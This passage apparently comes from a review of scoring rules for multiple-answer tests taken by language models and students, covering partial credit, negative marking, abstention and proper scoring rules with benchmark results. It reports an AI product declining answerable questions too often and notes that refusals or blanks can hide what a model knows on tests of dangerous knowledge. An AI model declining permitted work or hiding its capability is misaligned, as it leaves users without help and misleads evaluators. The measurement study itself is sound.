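Each additional selection puts at risk the credit already earned, so the belief needed to justify adding an option rises as the selection grows. A blank answer earns nothing, so selecting a first option risks nothing. Once chocolate is selected, grapes are worth adding only at a belief above 0.64. If grapes are added at a belief of 0.7, macadamia nuts then need 0.75. Under this rule, a test-taker may therefore leave out an option they think is probably right. For example, a test-taker with a belief of 0.6 in grapes should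 leave them out, even though they are more likely poisonous than not.

Giving a flat half mark for any incomplete but error-free selection encourages even more caution. The test-taker does best by selecting chocolate alone, with an expected score of 0.503, and should omit grapes despite a belief of 0.7 that they are correct. One correct option earns the same half mark as two, so adding a second helps only if it completes the key.

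### When few options are right

Per-option credit, by contrast, gives blank answers high scores when few options are right. If k of n options are right, a blank answer earns 1 − k/n, or 0.8 on a question with ten options and two right ones. A model that selects both right options and three wrong ones earns only 0.7 on that question.

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) uses select-all questions about the work of security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks. It has 609 questions on logs from malicious software and 588 on reports about attackers. The main score is exact match, and the Jaccard index is a secondary measure that gives partial credit. On exact match, 2025 models scored roughly 23–34% on the malware questions and 43–53% on the reports.

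Deason and colleagues also calculate what guessing would earn. On the malware questions, a guesser who first picks a random number of options and then picks that many at random would be right 0.6% of the time. One who always picks a single option would reach 4.3%, because 39% of the questions have only one right option. From their counts of right options, and their assumption of nine options per question, one can work out what three uninformed strategies would earn under other rules:

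| Strategy on the malware questions | Exact match | Per-option credit | Jaccard index | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select nothing | 0 | 0.74 | 0 | 0 |
| Select one option at random | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Select everything | 0.002 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.39 |

A model with a per-option score of 0.70 on these questions would have scored higher by leaving every question blank, so the score might lead a reader to overestimate what the model knows. Jaccard and F1 remove the reward for blanks because they give no credit for options rightly left out, but they make selecting everything the best of the three strategies. A published score is easier to judge if the tester also reports what these strategies would score on the same questions.

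### Half credit for incomplete answers

In *INS-ActBench*, Chen, Lin and Xu (2026) scored the same answers with and without partial credit. Their benchmark tests actuarial skill, and one part has 1,149 select-all items about insurance cases, with background documents averaging 58,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). The main results use exact match. In an appendix, they gave half credit to partly complete answers, and all nine models scored higher.

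The increase also shows what kinds of errors the models made. If any wrong selection still earns zero, as it must for the team's interpretation to hold, each percentage point gained represents 2% of answers that were incomplete but otherwise right. The last two columns are calculated on that basis.

| Model | Exact match | With half credit | Incomplete, nothing wrong | All other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
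| GPT-5.5 | 56.3% | 64.3% | 16% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.5% | 69.5% | 28% | 17% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 44.6% | 62.1% | 35% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.9% | 58.1% | 28% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.3% | 57.5% | 28% | 28% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 24.8% | 37.7% | 26% | 49% |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.0% | 31.2% | 20% | 59% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20.2% | 40.0% | 40% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 16.7% | 30.6% | 28% | 56% |

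Chen and colleagues conclude that the models more often missed right options than selected wrong ones. This is clearly true for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus. For three other models, omissions were about as common as all other errors. For the remaining four, including GPT-5.5, most failed answers contained at least one wrong option or were unusable. Gemini overtakes GPT-5.5 under half credit because more of its failures were omissions.

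The prompt stated that only a complete and error-free selection would earn credit, and it required at least two options. The half-credit scores therefore describe answers given under a different stated rule. If the prompt had stated the half-credit rule, the best strategy for maximising the score would have been to leave out more of the doubtful options.

Exact match can hide partial knowledge almost completely. *Instruction Boundary* (Ling, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested five now-superseded models on 150 questions with several right answers from MultiRC, a 2018 reading-comprehension set, and scored them by plain accuracy. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o got none right and the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 3.3%. The team noticed that models often named just one option. If a question has two right options and a model names only one of them, its answer earns 0.5 under Jaccard and 0.67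 under F1. Either score would have helped to distinguish a model that found one right answer and stopped from one that misunderstood the text.

### Is the extra information worth the hedging?

The main argument for partial credit is that exact match throws away information that the tester already has. Take again a model that judges each option rightly with probability a and makes independent errors. The number of options it gets right is the best available evidence about a. Whether it got the whole question right carries only a fraction of that evidence:

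n × aⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − a) ÷ (1 − aⁿ).

A tester who scores by exact match needs more questions than one who gives partial credit to estimate equally precisely what share of options a model gets right. With five options per question, the tester needs 1.25 times as many questions if the model is right on 90% of options and about 3.6 times as many if it is right on 60%. With ten options and 70% accuracy, the tester needs eight times as many. Partial credit is therefore most useful when models are weak or questions have many options.

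Research on students supports the argument. In *Defining a Partial Credit Scoring Model for Multiple Response Test Items*, by Smith, Abdulkader and colleagues, experts decided which combinations of options in a physics test deserved some credit, and the team used students' answers instead of a fixed formula to set the amounts. On data from six US universities, this scoring improved the statistical quality of the select-all items and had almost no effect on the other items. The method suits a test with a stable set of questions and many past answers, which developers of a new benchmark for language models rarely have.

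Single-answer questions can also reward partial knowledge. Under elimination scoring, which *Check The Scoreboard* traces to 1956 work by Coombs and colleagues, a model marks options as wrong and earns credit according to how many it rules out. Per-option scoring on a select-all item rewards the same knowledge if it gives credit for leaving a wrong option unselected.

One reply is that partly right answers may not deserve much credit. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) applies Vietnam's official marking rules to language models, using 632 items from 21 exams. The scheme is convex, so each further correct judgement within a question adds more to the score than the one before. Compared with plain accuracy, it lowers Qwen3.5-27B's score by 0.042 points per question, enough to drop it 13 percentile places on the 2025 history exam. The weakest model loses 0.159 points, because its errors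 are spread more thinly across questions. The paper defends convex credit as a way for an institution to avoid giving credit "for knowledge it cannot rely on". This is a reason to give less credit for an incomplete answer, but it does not justify giving none in every case, because how reliable a partly right answer has to be depends on how it will be used.

Hedging is the more serious objection because it can raise a score without any gain in knowledge. Lipton and colleagues prove that if a program has no information to tell the cases apart, it maximises expected F1 by marking them all positive. They also saw this in practice with a program they built to tag biomedical articles with 26,853 subject terms, using cut-offs chosen to maximise the average F1 across terms. The program assigned several rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles, though it had almost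 no useful information about them. Its good results on other terms could mask the problem.

The objection does not apply when a tester only rescores stored answers. When the rule does influence the answers, a tester could choose per-option credit, which does not reward hedging, and report the score of a blank answer beside it. A tester could also subtract marks for wrong selections.

Lipton and colleagues point out that separate figures for precision and recall are more informative than F1 alone. Precision is the share of selected options that are right. On the dog item, {A, B} has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.67, while selecting all five foods has a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 1. The F1 scores are 0.80 and 0.75, so F1 alone shows little difference between a careful answer and an indiscriminate one. With separate figures, readers can also decide for themselves which mistake is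 worse. Deason and colleagues write that security analysts need detection with few false alarms, but their partial-credit measure, the Jaccard index, deducts less for a false alarm than for an omission.

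## Negative marking and the option to leave blanks

Under F1 and the Jaccard index, a wrong selection lowers the score by an amount that depends on the rest of the answer. Negative marking instead lets the tester set the penalty directly. In the simplest version, a right selection earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points, and an unselected option earns nothing.

### How sure a test-taker should be

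Selecting an option with belief p gains 1 point with probability p and loses k points with probability 1 − p. It therefore changes the expected score by

p − k(1 − p),

which is positive when p is greater than k/(1 + k). The break-even probability is 0.5 for k = 1 and 0.75 for k = 3. Because the points for different options simply add up, every option has the same break-even, and links between the options don't affect it.

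On the dog-food question, the beliefs were 0.9 for chocolate (A), 0.7 for grapes (B), 0.45 for macadamia nuts (C), 0.2 for carrots (D) and 0.1 for rice (E). The best selection shrinks as the penalty grows:

| Penalty k | Break-even probability | Best selection | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | all five | 2.35 |
| 1/3 | 0.25 | {A, B, C} | 1.73 |
| 1 | 0.50 | {A, B} | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0.75 | {A} | 0.60 |
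| 19 | 0.95 | nothing | 0 |

A tester can also start from a threshold t and set the penalty k to t/(1 − t), so that selecting an option is worthwhile only when the belief that it is correct is above t. For a threshold of 0.9, k is 9.

With k = 1, negative marking has the same best answers as per-option credit, because the number of options handled correctly equals the plus/minus score plus the question's number of wrong options, which is fixed. The two rules score blanks differently. On the malware questions discussed earlier, a blank answer earned 0.74 under per-option credit. Under negative marking, a blank earns 0 on every question, so a reader can't mistake its score for knowledge.

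### A floor brings hedging back

Without a floor, an item's score can be negative. On the dog item, someone who selects only carrots and rice loses two points when k = 1. An examiner may prefer to count any negative item score as zero, but this changes the best answer:

| Selection | Expected score, no floor | Expected score, floor at zero |
|---|---|---|
| {A} | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| {A, B} | 1.20 | 1.26 |
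| {A, B, C} | 1.10 | 1.35 |
| {A, B, C, D} | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| all five | −0.30 | 0.62 |

With the floor, the test-taker should select macadamia nuts despite thinking them probably harmless. If exactly one of chocolate and grapes is right, those two selections cancel out to zero, so adding the nuts would earn a point if right and leave the score at zero if wrong. Given the test-taker's beliefs about chocolate and grapes, the break-even probability for selecting the nuts falls from 0.5 to 0.39.

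With k = 1, earlier right and wrong selections can cancel out exactly only if there is an even number of them. The floor therefore lowers the break-even for a first, third or fifth selection and leaves it at 0.5 for a second or fourth. The break-even for a first selection is zero, since a wrong answer then earns the same as a blank.

People who know nothing gain a good deal from a floor of zero on each question's score. If a test-taker thinks each of five options independently has a 0.5 probability of being correct, any set of selections has an expected score of zero without the floor. With the floor, selecting everything scores 0.94 points on average, out of an average maximum of 2.5. An examiner who wants to avoid negative results could instead apply the floor to the total for the whole test. A wrong selection would still lose a point for anyone whose total is safely above zero.

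### Declining a whole question

An examiner can also add a penalty to exact match, so that a perfect selection scores 1 point, any other selection loses k points, and declining the question scores 0. Answering then raises the expected score only if the most probable key has a probability above k/(1 + k).

For the dog item, the most probable key is {A, B}, with a probability of 0.2495. With a penalty of one third, answering breaks even at a probability of 0.25, so leaving the item blank is better, though by less than a thousandth of a point. The test-taker should therefore leave it blank despite being 90% sure about chocolate. A tester who sees only the blank can't distinguish this person from someone who has never heard that chocolate is bad for dogs.

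The same penalty is stricter on longer questions. Suppose that a test-taker is equally sure of each judgement and that the judgements are independent. The table shows how sure they must be about each option before answering pays:

| Penalty k | Chance of a perfect selection needed | Belief per option, 5 options | Belief per option, 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
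| 3 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

A much smaller penalty, 1/30, is enough to bring the expected score of a blind guess among the 31 non-empty selections to zero. Larger penalties also deter people who know a lot about the question from answering.

If a question may have no right options, an empty selection means "none of these" and can't also mean "I decline". The tester must then provide a separate way to decline, such as an extra box or an agreed word.

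### Declining to judge a single option

An empty checkbox is also ambiguous for a single option, because the test-taker may have judged the option false or skipped it. The answer sheet needs to separate these two cases. For example, the test-taker could mark each option true, mark it false or leave it blank, earning 1 point for a right judgement, losing k points for a wrong one and scoring 0 for a blank. Judging an option then raises the expected score only if the more likely judgement has a probability above k/(1 + k) of being right.

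With k = 3, the test-taker needs to be 75% sure of an answer before marking it. The best response marks chocolate true and carrots and rice false, and leaves grapes and macadamia nuts blank. Its expected score is 1.4, compared with 0.4 for judging all five. It also shows that the test-taker believes carrots and rice are harmless and is unsure about grapes and macadamia nuts, which selecting chocolate alone could not show.

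The penalty must be larger than 1 to have this effect. One of the two judgements always has a probability of at least 0.5, so with k = 1 a blank is never better than the more likely judgement.

Giving credit for blanks creates the same incentives as penalising errors. In the first section's example, a "not sure" mark earned 0.75 of an option's credit and mistakes lost nothing. That rule and the penalty of 3 lead to the same best response, because one set of scores is a rescaled version of the other. In general, a credit of t for abstaining matches a penalty of t/(1 − t). The reported scores can still look very different, since a blank test earns 75% under the credit rule and 0 under the penalty rule.

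### Plus/minus scoring in the NCLEX

The NCLEX, the licensing examination for nurses in the United States, long scored select-all items by exact match. Houchen (2021), in *Next Generation NCLEX® Updates*, proposed partial credit for the redesigned exam's questions on clinical judgement. Where candidates may select any number of options, the rule adds a point for each correct selection, subtracts one for each wrong selection and raises any negative total to zero.

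On the dog item, this rule would give 2 points to {A, B}, 3 to {A, B, C}, 2 to someone who also adds carrots, and 1 to someone who selects everything. It is the floored rule analysed above, so a candidate with the example beliefs should hedge on macadamia nuts.

Williams and Betts (2025), in *Future Enhancement*, work through two answers for the REx-PN, an exam for practical nurses run by the same organisation. One candidate selects two right options and one wrong one and earns 1 point. Another selects one right option and two wrong ones, for a total of −1, and earns 0. If the second candidate had selected another wrong option, the score would still have been 0.

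Houchen proposed making no deduction for wrong selections when candidates must select an announced number of options. A deduction is unnecessary because, if everybody selects exactly N options, each wrong selection takes the place of another option. Subtracting a point for each one would change the score from the number of hits to twice that number minus N, which ranks the answers in the same order.

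A third rule covers linked answers, such as a doubtful medical order and the reason for doubting it. Candidates earn the point only if they get the whole group right. This applies exact match to part of the question, and it makes sense when one answer is worthless without the other.

Williams and Betts explain that the exam uses a statistical model to place candidates and questions on a common scale, based on each question's difficulty, rather than simply adding up points. More points on a question still raise the estimate of ability, so the incentive to hedge remains. Williams and Betts favour partial credit because it keeps information that right-or-wrong scoring discards. The floor loses some of that information because it gives blanks the same score as answers with more errors than hits.

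### Partial marks and a deduction in JEE Advanced

JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, combines a bonus for complete answers with a penalty for any error. Its select-all questions have four options, at least one of which is right. A complete answer earns 4 marks. An incomplete answer with no wrong options earns 1 mark for each option selected, and a blank earns 0. Any answer that includes a wrong option lost 2 marks in JEE (Advanced) (2025) and loses 1 in JEE (Advanced) (2026).

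A single wrong option loses all the partial marks. The deduction applies to the whole answer, so a second wrong option doesn't lower the score further. Without the rice, the dog item has four options and fits the scheme. {A, B} then earns 2 marks and {A, B, C} earns 4, but adding carrots to {A, B, C} lowers the score from 4 to −1.

The next table gives the expected marks for the example beliefs, taking into account that at least one option must be right:

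| Selection | No deduction | Deduction of 1 (2026) | Deduction of 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 1.27 | 1.19 | 1.10 |
| {A, B} | 1.84 | 1.48 | 1.12 |
| {A, B, C} | 1.09 | 0.38 | −0.33 |
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best answer is {A, B} in every column, but under the 2025 scheme its expected score is only slightly higher than that of chocolate alone. With the other beliefs held fixed, adding grapes raises the expected score if the belief in grapes is above 0.70 under the 2025 scheme or 0.64 under the 2026 scheme. Without a deduction, the threshold would be 0.55.

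Halving the deduction also made blind guessing gain marks on average. In the second paper of JEE (Advanced) (2026), five of the ten select-all questions in mathematics and physics have two right options and five have three, according to the provisional keys. A candidate who ticked one option at random on each question would be right 62.5% of the time and gain a quarter of a mark per question on average. Under the 2025 deduction, the same guesses would have lost an eighth of a mark per question on average.

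In 2023, Arora, Singh and Mausam published JEEBench, a set of 515 problems from this exam, in *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?*. The best model at the time, GPT-4, scored below 40%. They found that prompting alone did not get GPT-4 to weigh the risk of negative marks. It did better when they sampled several answers to each problem, used the agreement between them as a measure of confidence, and kept only answers above a cut-off. The score no longer reflects what models can do, but the method still shows how a developer can apply a break-even threshold outside the model.

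More recent scores don't always include the deduction. *HinTel-AlignBench* (2025), a benchmark for Hindi and Telugu, has a section of JEE questions. It gives 1 for selecting all the correct options, 0.25 for each correct option selected if some are missing, and 0 if any selected option is wrong. These are the official marks divided by four, with the penalty removed.

If a model answers half the questions perfectly and includes a wrong option in the rest, it scores 50% on *HinTel-AlignBench*, but would receive 37.5% under the 2026 scheme and 25% under the 2025 one. Without the penalty, leaving a question blank has no advantage. The benchmark also gives zero for some language and format errors, including English reasoning in a Hindi response and any explanation where the prompt asked for the answer alone. A low score may therefore partly reflect these errors, and it isn't directly comparable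 with a student's result.

### The dispute over correction for guessing

Educational testers have argued about penalties for about a century, mostly over questions with a single right answer. The classic penalty, called correction for guessing, deducts 1/(n − 1) of a point for a wrong answer to a question with n options. On a five-option question, a blind guesser gains a point one time in five and loses a quarter of a point the other four times, which averages zero. Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, trace this rule to Holzinger in 1924. It is one of 21 scoring rules in their review, the harshest of which deducts 3 points.

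A true-or-false judgement has two possible answers, so n is 2 and the penalty for a wrong answer is a full point. Plus/minus scoring on a select-all item applies the same penalty to each option the test-taker wrongly selects.

Under the classic penalty, k = 1/(n − 1), blind guessing gains nothing on average, but choosing the most likely option never has a lower expected score than leaving a blank. Substituting this k into the break-even formula gives a probability of 1/n, and the most likely of n options always has at least that probability. A student who can rule out just one of five options should therefore guess among the other four, for an expected gain of 0.06 points.

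In *To Guess or Not to Guess* (1993), Budescu and Bar-Hillel pointed out that examiners typically combine negative-marking formulas with instructions that discourage guessing. Students who take the instructions seriously then lose marks relative to students who understand the formula. Budescu and Bar-Hillel preferred to count only right answers, since everyone should then answer every question and differences in motivation matter less.

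Leaving questions blank can lower a score substantially. If two students can each narrow 20 five-option questions down to two equally likely answers, one who leaves all 20 blank scores zero, while one who guesses gains 7.5 points on average. The guesser has only about a 1 in 800 chance of scoring below zero, so even a cautious person should guess if they consider the test as a whole. Someone who considers each question separately, and dislikes losing a quarter of a point more than they like gaining a full point, may still leave them all blank, and their lower score would reflect their attitude to risk.

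Other researchers defend penalties. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* (Vanderoost, Janssen and colleagues, 2018) summarises a 2010 analysis by Espinosa and Gardeazabal, who agree that negative marking puts risk-averse students at a disadvantage. But they find that this mainly affects students who know little, and that the reduction in measurement error outweighs it. They recommend a higher penalty. This answers part of the decision-theoretic objection, because a penalty above 1/(n − 1) gives students with weak knowledge a reason to leave blanks.

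Evidence is mixed on whether penalties for wrong answers disadvantage women. Women often act more cautiously than men in studies of risk, so several researchers have looked for a gender gap in tests with these penalties. According to Vanderoost and colleagues, one study of Finnish university entrance exams found that women skipped more questions than was best for their chances of admission. Another study, of a low-stakes life-science test, found no significant difference. Anxiety, preparation and the stakes of a test can also produce such gaps, so a difference in blanks doesn't measure risk aversion alone.

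### Elimination testing in Belgium

One response to the objection is to let students express doubt without choosing between a guess and a blank. Elimination testing, which rewards partial knowledge, lets a student who is undecided between two of five answers cross out the other three.

At KU Leuven, a Belgian university, Vanderoost and colleagues compared elimination testing with the classic penalty in real exams taken by 683 medical students. If a student crosses out x wrong options and keeps the right one, the score is

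x/((n − x)(n − 1)).

A student who crosses out the right answer on a question with n options loses 1/(n − 1) of a point. With five options, a student who keeps two earns 3/8 of a point if one of them is right. If the student instead picked one of those two at random, they would gain 1 point or lose 1/4, which also averages 3/8. The rule in effect lets students take the average score instead of gambling, which should appeal to anyone who dislikes risk.

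The exchange is fair only if the remaining options are equally likely. A student who gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 scores 0.5 on average by picking the likelier one and 0.375 by keeping both. An older version of the rule reveals such doubts better. It awards a quarter of a point for each wrong option crossed out and deducts a full point for crossing out the right answer, so crossing out an option raises the expected score only if that option is more than 80% likely to be wrong. This student would keep both options and score 0.75. Several earlier studies found that the older version raises average marks, and the Leuven team chose the newer one to avoid this increase.

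Each student sat one exam under elimination testing and another under the classic penalty. In paediatrics the first-year master's students used elimination and the second-years the penalty, and in gynaecology the two groups swapped. Average marks did not differ significantly between the rules once the analysis allowed for grades, gender and exam date. The way students answered did change:

- With elimination testing, the share of questions left blank was about 5 percentage points lower on average.
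- Answers that committed to a single option were about 11 percentage points less common.
- Students expressed doubt on 15–19% of questions, and at least 95% of them did so at least once.
- In gynaecology, women left more blanks than men under the penalty, and elimination testing greatly reduced the gap. In paediatrics there was no such gap to begin with.

Vanderoost and colleagues interpret the fall in single-option answers as less guessing, but they acknowledge that cautious students may have kept a second option even when they were fairly sure of the first. No student answered the same question under both rules, so the data can't show which explanation is right. If the second is right, risk aversion still affects answers under elimination testing, but it leads students to express doubt instead of leaving blanks.

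Students strongly agreed that crossing out options took longer, since even someone who knew the answer had to fill in four circles. Some students and teachers also questioned whether a future doctor should earn marks without ruling out a dangerous option. Students reported less stress under elimination testing, but only about a quarter of them answered the questionnaire, and their preference for the method was not statistically significant.

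The Leuven paper cites work by Bereby-Meyer and colleagues, who found that students took greater risks when they marked the options to keep than when they marked the options to reject. A tester who switches between "select the right options" and "cross out the wrong ones" may therefore change the answers even if the scoring stays the same.

### Does the objection apply to language models?

The objection applies to language models even if they do not fear losing a quarter of a point. It holds whenever two test-takers with the same knowledge differ in how readily they answer, and training or a system prompt could easily produce such a difference between models.

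Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, provide some evidence from short factual questions with one right answer. They tested three commercial products that search a set of documents before answering. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4 and declining earned 0, so answering paid above a belief of 0.8. The products were not told the rule. When they did answer, all three were right 97–98% of the time, but they declined at very different rates:

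| Product | Right answers | Declined | Penalised score | Penalised score without the extra rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini RAG | 96.8% | 0.2% | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| OpenAI RAG | 94.8% | 3.3% | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| CustomGPT.ai RAG | 86.6% | 11.1% | 0.77 | 0.78 |

Gemini's product gave the most right answers, but OpenAI's scored highest when each error lost 4 points. Part of OpenAI's lead comes from an extra rule. For 18 of the 1,000 questions, the documents did not contain the answer, and any attempt to answer these lost 4 points even if it was right. The last column, calculated from the published counts, removes that rule, and OpenAI's lead shrinks from 0.07 to about 0.02.

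The third product shows how caution can lower a score. It declined to answer most often and came last, even though Do Rosario and colleagues work for the company that makes it. In pilot runs, a third of its failures were refusals to answer when the retrieved text contained the answer. These refusals seem much like the student's decision to leave 20 promising questions blank.

It doesn't prove that the three products had the same level of knowledge. A product that declines the hardest questions will look accurate on the rest, regardless of its overall knowledge. The prompts also differed in that the OpenAI and Gemini products were instructed to decline when the documents didn't contain the answer, while the CustomGPT.ai product was not.

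Prompts can have the same old problem as exam instructions. The negative-marking prompt in *Check The Scoreboard* states the classic penalty and tells the model to "abstain if you are not confident". On a four-option question, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 0.25. A model that is 40% sure would gain 0.2 points on average by answering, yet it could reasonably read the instruction as a reason to abstain. If it does, its score will partly reflect how it interprets "confident". A tester can avoid this by stating the break-even probability in the prompt. A later section discusses whether models act on a stated penalty.

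How much the objection matters depends on the purpose of the score. A university wants an exam to measure what students have learned, so their willingness to take risks gets in the way. A company choosing a model to answer customers' questions may want to measure that willingness, because a model that answers too readily will mislead people and one that declines too readily will be of little use. The objection is also serious for a test of dangerous knowledge, because blanks, like the refusals discussed earlier, can hide what a model knows.

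Testers can check for excessive caution more easily with models than with students, because a model can answer the same question twice in separate sessions, once with the option to decline and once without. The tester then counts how many of the declined questions the model gets right when it has to answer. With a penalty of 4, a model that gets more than 80% of them right was declining too often, and its penalised score understates its knowledge.

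## Asking for a probability for each option

Negative marking shows only whether a belief is above or below the break-even probability. With a penalty of 3, for example, selecting chocolate looks the same whether the belief is 0.76 or 0.99. To distinguish these beliefs, a tester can ask for the probability that each of the five foods is in the key.

The tester also needs a rule for scoring the probabilities. The obvious rule, which awards points equal to the probability given to the correct outcome, rewards exaggeration. Under this rule, a report of 0.7 for grapes earns 0.7 points if grapes are in the key and 0.3 if they are not. Someone who believes the probability is 0.7 would earn 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points on average by reporting 0.7, but 0.7 points by reporting 1. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper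 if no report has a higher expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score.

### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the reported probability and the correct value, which is 1 if the option is in the key and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better. A report of 0.7 for grapes scores 0.3² = 0.09 if grapes are in the key and 0.7² = 0.49 if they aren't.

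A short calculation shows that the rule is strictly proper. Someone who believes p and reports q expects to lose

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the report. The second is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise, so the honest report is the only optimal one. *Scoring Rules*, an online chapter on forecasting, explains that the quadratic term removes the incentive to push reports all the way to 0 or 1.

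The next table applies the formula to the example beliefs, first for honest reports and then for reports that round each belief to 0 or 1.

| Option | Belief | Expected squared error, honest | Expected squared error, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: dark chocolate | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| B: grapes | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| C: macadamia nuts | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| D: carrots | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| E: plain boiled rice | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
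| Average | | 0.16 | 0.23 |

More than half of the increase comes from the nuts, where rounding removes the most uncertainty. The rounded reports are equivalent to selecting {A, B}. A report of 0 or 1 has a squared error of 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong, so the average is the share of options marked wrongly. Per-option credit is therefore 1 minus the Brier score when only reports of 0 and 1 are allowed. The expected score of 0.77 in earlier sections is 1 − 0.23.

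The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. The loss is −ln q for an option in the key and −ln(1 − q) for one outside it. The expected loss is lowest where p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), which again requires q = p. Honest reports on the dog item have an expected loss of 0.49 per option.

The two rules differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. If someone reports a probability of 0.99 that carrots are poisonous, the Brier loss is 0.98 and the logarithmic loss is 4.6. Raising the report to 0.9999 hardly changes the Brier loss but doubles the logarithmic loss to 9.2. A report of 1 would make the logarithmic loss infinite, and so would make the average for the whole test infinite. Testers who use the logarithmic score usually need to limit reports to a range, such as 0.01 to 0.99.

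Published Brier scores also differ in scale. Some formulas, including the one in *Scoring Rules*, add up the squared errors for all possible outcomes. For a yes-or-no event, that doubles the score, so the 0.16 above would become 0.32.

### How options depend on one another

Gneiting and Raftery note that a sum of proper rules is proper. Adding up the Brier scores of five options therefore keeps the incentive to report each probability honestly. However, a reader can't tell from the five probabilities whether the test-taker thinks the options are linked.

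Two test-takers can both believe, as in the earlier example, that grapes and raisins each have a 0.7 chance of being poisonous, yet disagree about the chance that both are. That chance is 0.49 for a test-taker who treats the foods as unrelated and 0.7 for one who is sure that either both are poisonous or neither is. Both test-takers report 0.7 for each food, so they get the same score whatever the answer key is.

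A tester can bring out the difference by asking for the probability of each complete key and applying the logarithmic score to the probability given to the correct key. The second person would report 0.7 for "both" and 0.3 for "neither", and expect a loss of 0.61. If they instead reported the four probabilities that follow from treating the foods as unrelated, their expected loss would be 1.22, so the score rewards them for stating the link.

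A five-option item has 32 possible keys, only one of which is right. If the options are independent, the logarithmic score for the whole key is the sum of the scores for the separate options. On the dog item, the test-taker gave the actual key a probability of 0.204, so the loss is −ln 0.204 = 1.59, and the five separate losses also add up to 1.59.

Asking about whole keys takes much more work. The test-taker must give 31 probabilities for five options (the last follows from the others) and 1,023 for ten. Most will be tiny, and a careless zero for the correct key means an infinite logarithmic loss. A quicker method is to ask about the options one at a time, revealing the truth about each before asking about the next. For example, the test-taker might learn that chocolate is in the key and then be asked how likely grapes are to be in it. The probability of a complete key is the product of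 these conditional probabilities, so their logarithmic losses add up to the loss for the whole key. This takes only five probabilities for five options, but it shows only the probability of the actual key, and a language model's answers may depend on the order of the questions.

For most select-all tests, separate probabilities are enough, since links between options affect the best answer only under some rules, such as exact match.

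### A proper rule as many penalties at once

Negative marking tests a model's belief about each option at one break-even probability, set by the penalty, and the Brier score is equivalent to testing that belief at every break-even probability.

Ten hypothetical negatively marked tests have break-even probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. In the test with break-even probability t, selecting a wrong option loses t points and missing a right one loses 1 − t. This is the earlier rule with a penalty of t/(1 − t), rescaled. The test-taker reports one probability per option, and a program selects the option in every test whose break-even probability is lower than the reported one.

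With a report of 0.7, the program selects grapes in seven tests and omits them in the three with break-evens of 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. Grapes are in the key, so the penalties for these omissions are 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. The average penalty over ten tests is 0.045, and twice that is 0.09, the Brier score for a report of 0.7. For carrots, a report of 0.2 leads to two wrong selections, with penalties of 0.05 and 0.15. Twice the average over ten tests is 0.04, which is again the Brier score (0.2²).

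Exaggerating a probability loses points because it adds bad selections. If the test-taker believes 0.7 for grapes but reports 0.9, the program also selects grapes in the tests at 0.75 and 0.85, which raises the expected loss in those tests by 0.05 and 0.15. Twice the average increase across all the tests is 0.04, which is the (q − p)² from the proof. An honest report leads to the best choice in every test, so it is also best for any weighted average of the tests.

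The converse also holds: *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) shows that, apart from technical exceptions, every proper rule for a yes-or-no event is a weighted average of such single-threshold tests. It credits the result to Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) and Schervish (1989), and extends it to other kinds of forecast. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives an accessible proof of Schervish's version and adds that a rule is strictly proper only if every interval of thresholds has some weight, because otherwise two different reports could get the same score whatever the outcome.

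Choosing a proper rule therefore means choosing how much weight to give each break-even point, or threshold. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows that accuracy, which is per-option credit on a select-all item, puts all its weight on the threshold of 0.5. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score gives a threshold t a weight proportional to 1/(t(1 − t)), which is about 25 times as high at 0.99 as at 0.5.

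*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) points out that these weights can make the two scores rank forecasts differently. Suppose two models each judge 100 options and get 97 right. One always gives its judgement a probability of 0.999, and the other always gives 0.9. The first model has the better Brier score, 0.030 against 0.034, because 0.999 is closer to the true rate of 0.97. The second has the better logarithmic score, 0.17 against 0.21, because the first was nearly certain of its three wrong judgements.

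If the tester knows how people will use the answers, both standard weightings may be unsuitable. Flores and colleagues derive versions of both scores that cover only a chosen range of thresholds. If an application acts on an answer only when its probability of being right exceeds some threshold between 80% and 95%, a tester could average over that range. The resulting score is proper but not strictly proper, because it gives reports of 0.3 and 0.6 the same score.

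Researchers seldom report proper scores. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no predictions at two of them. Fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score.

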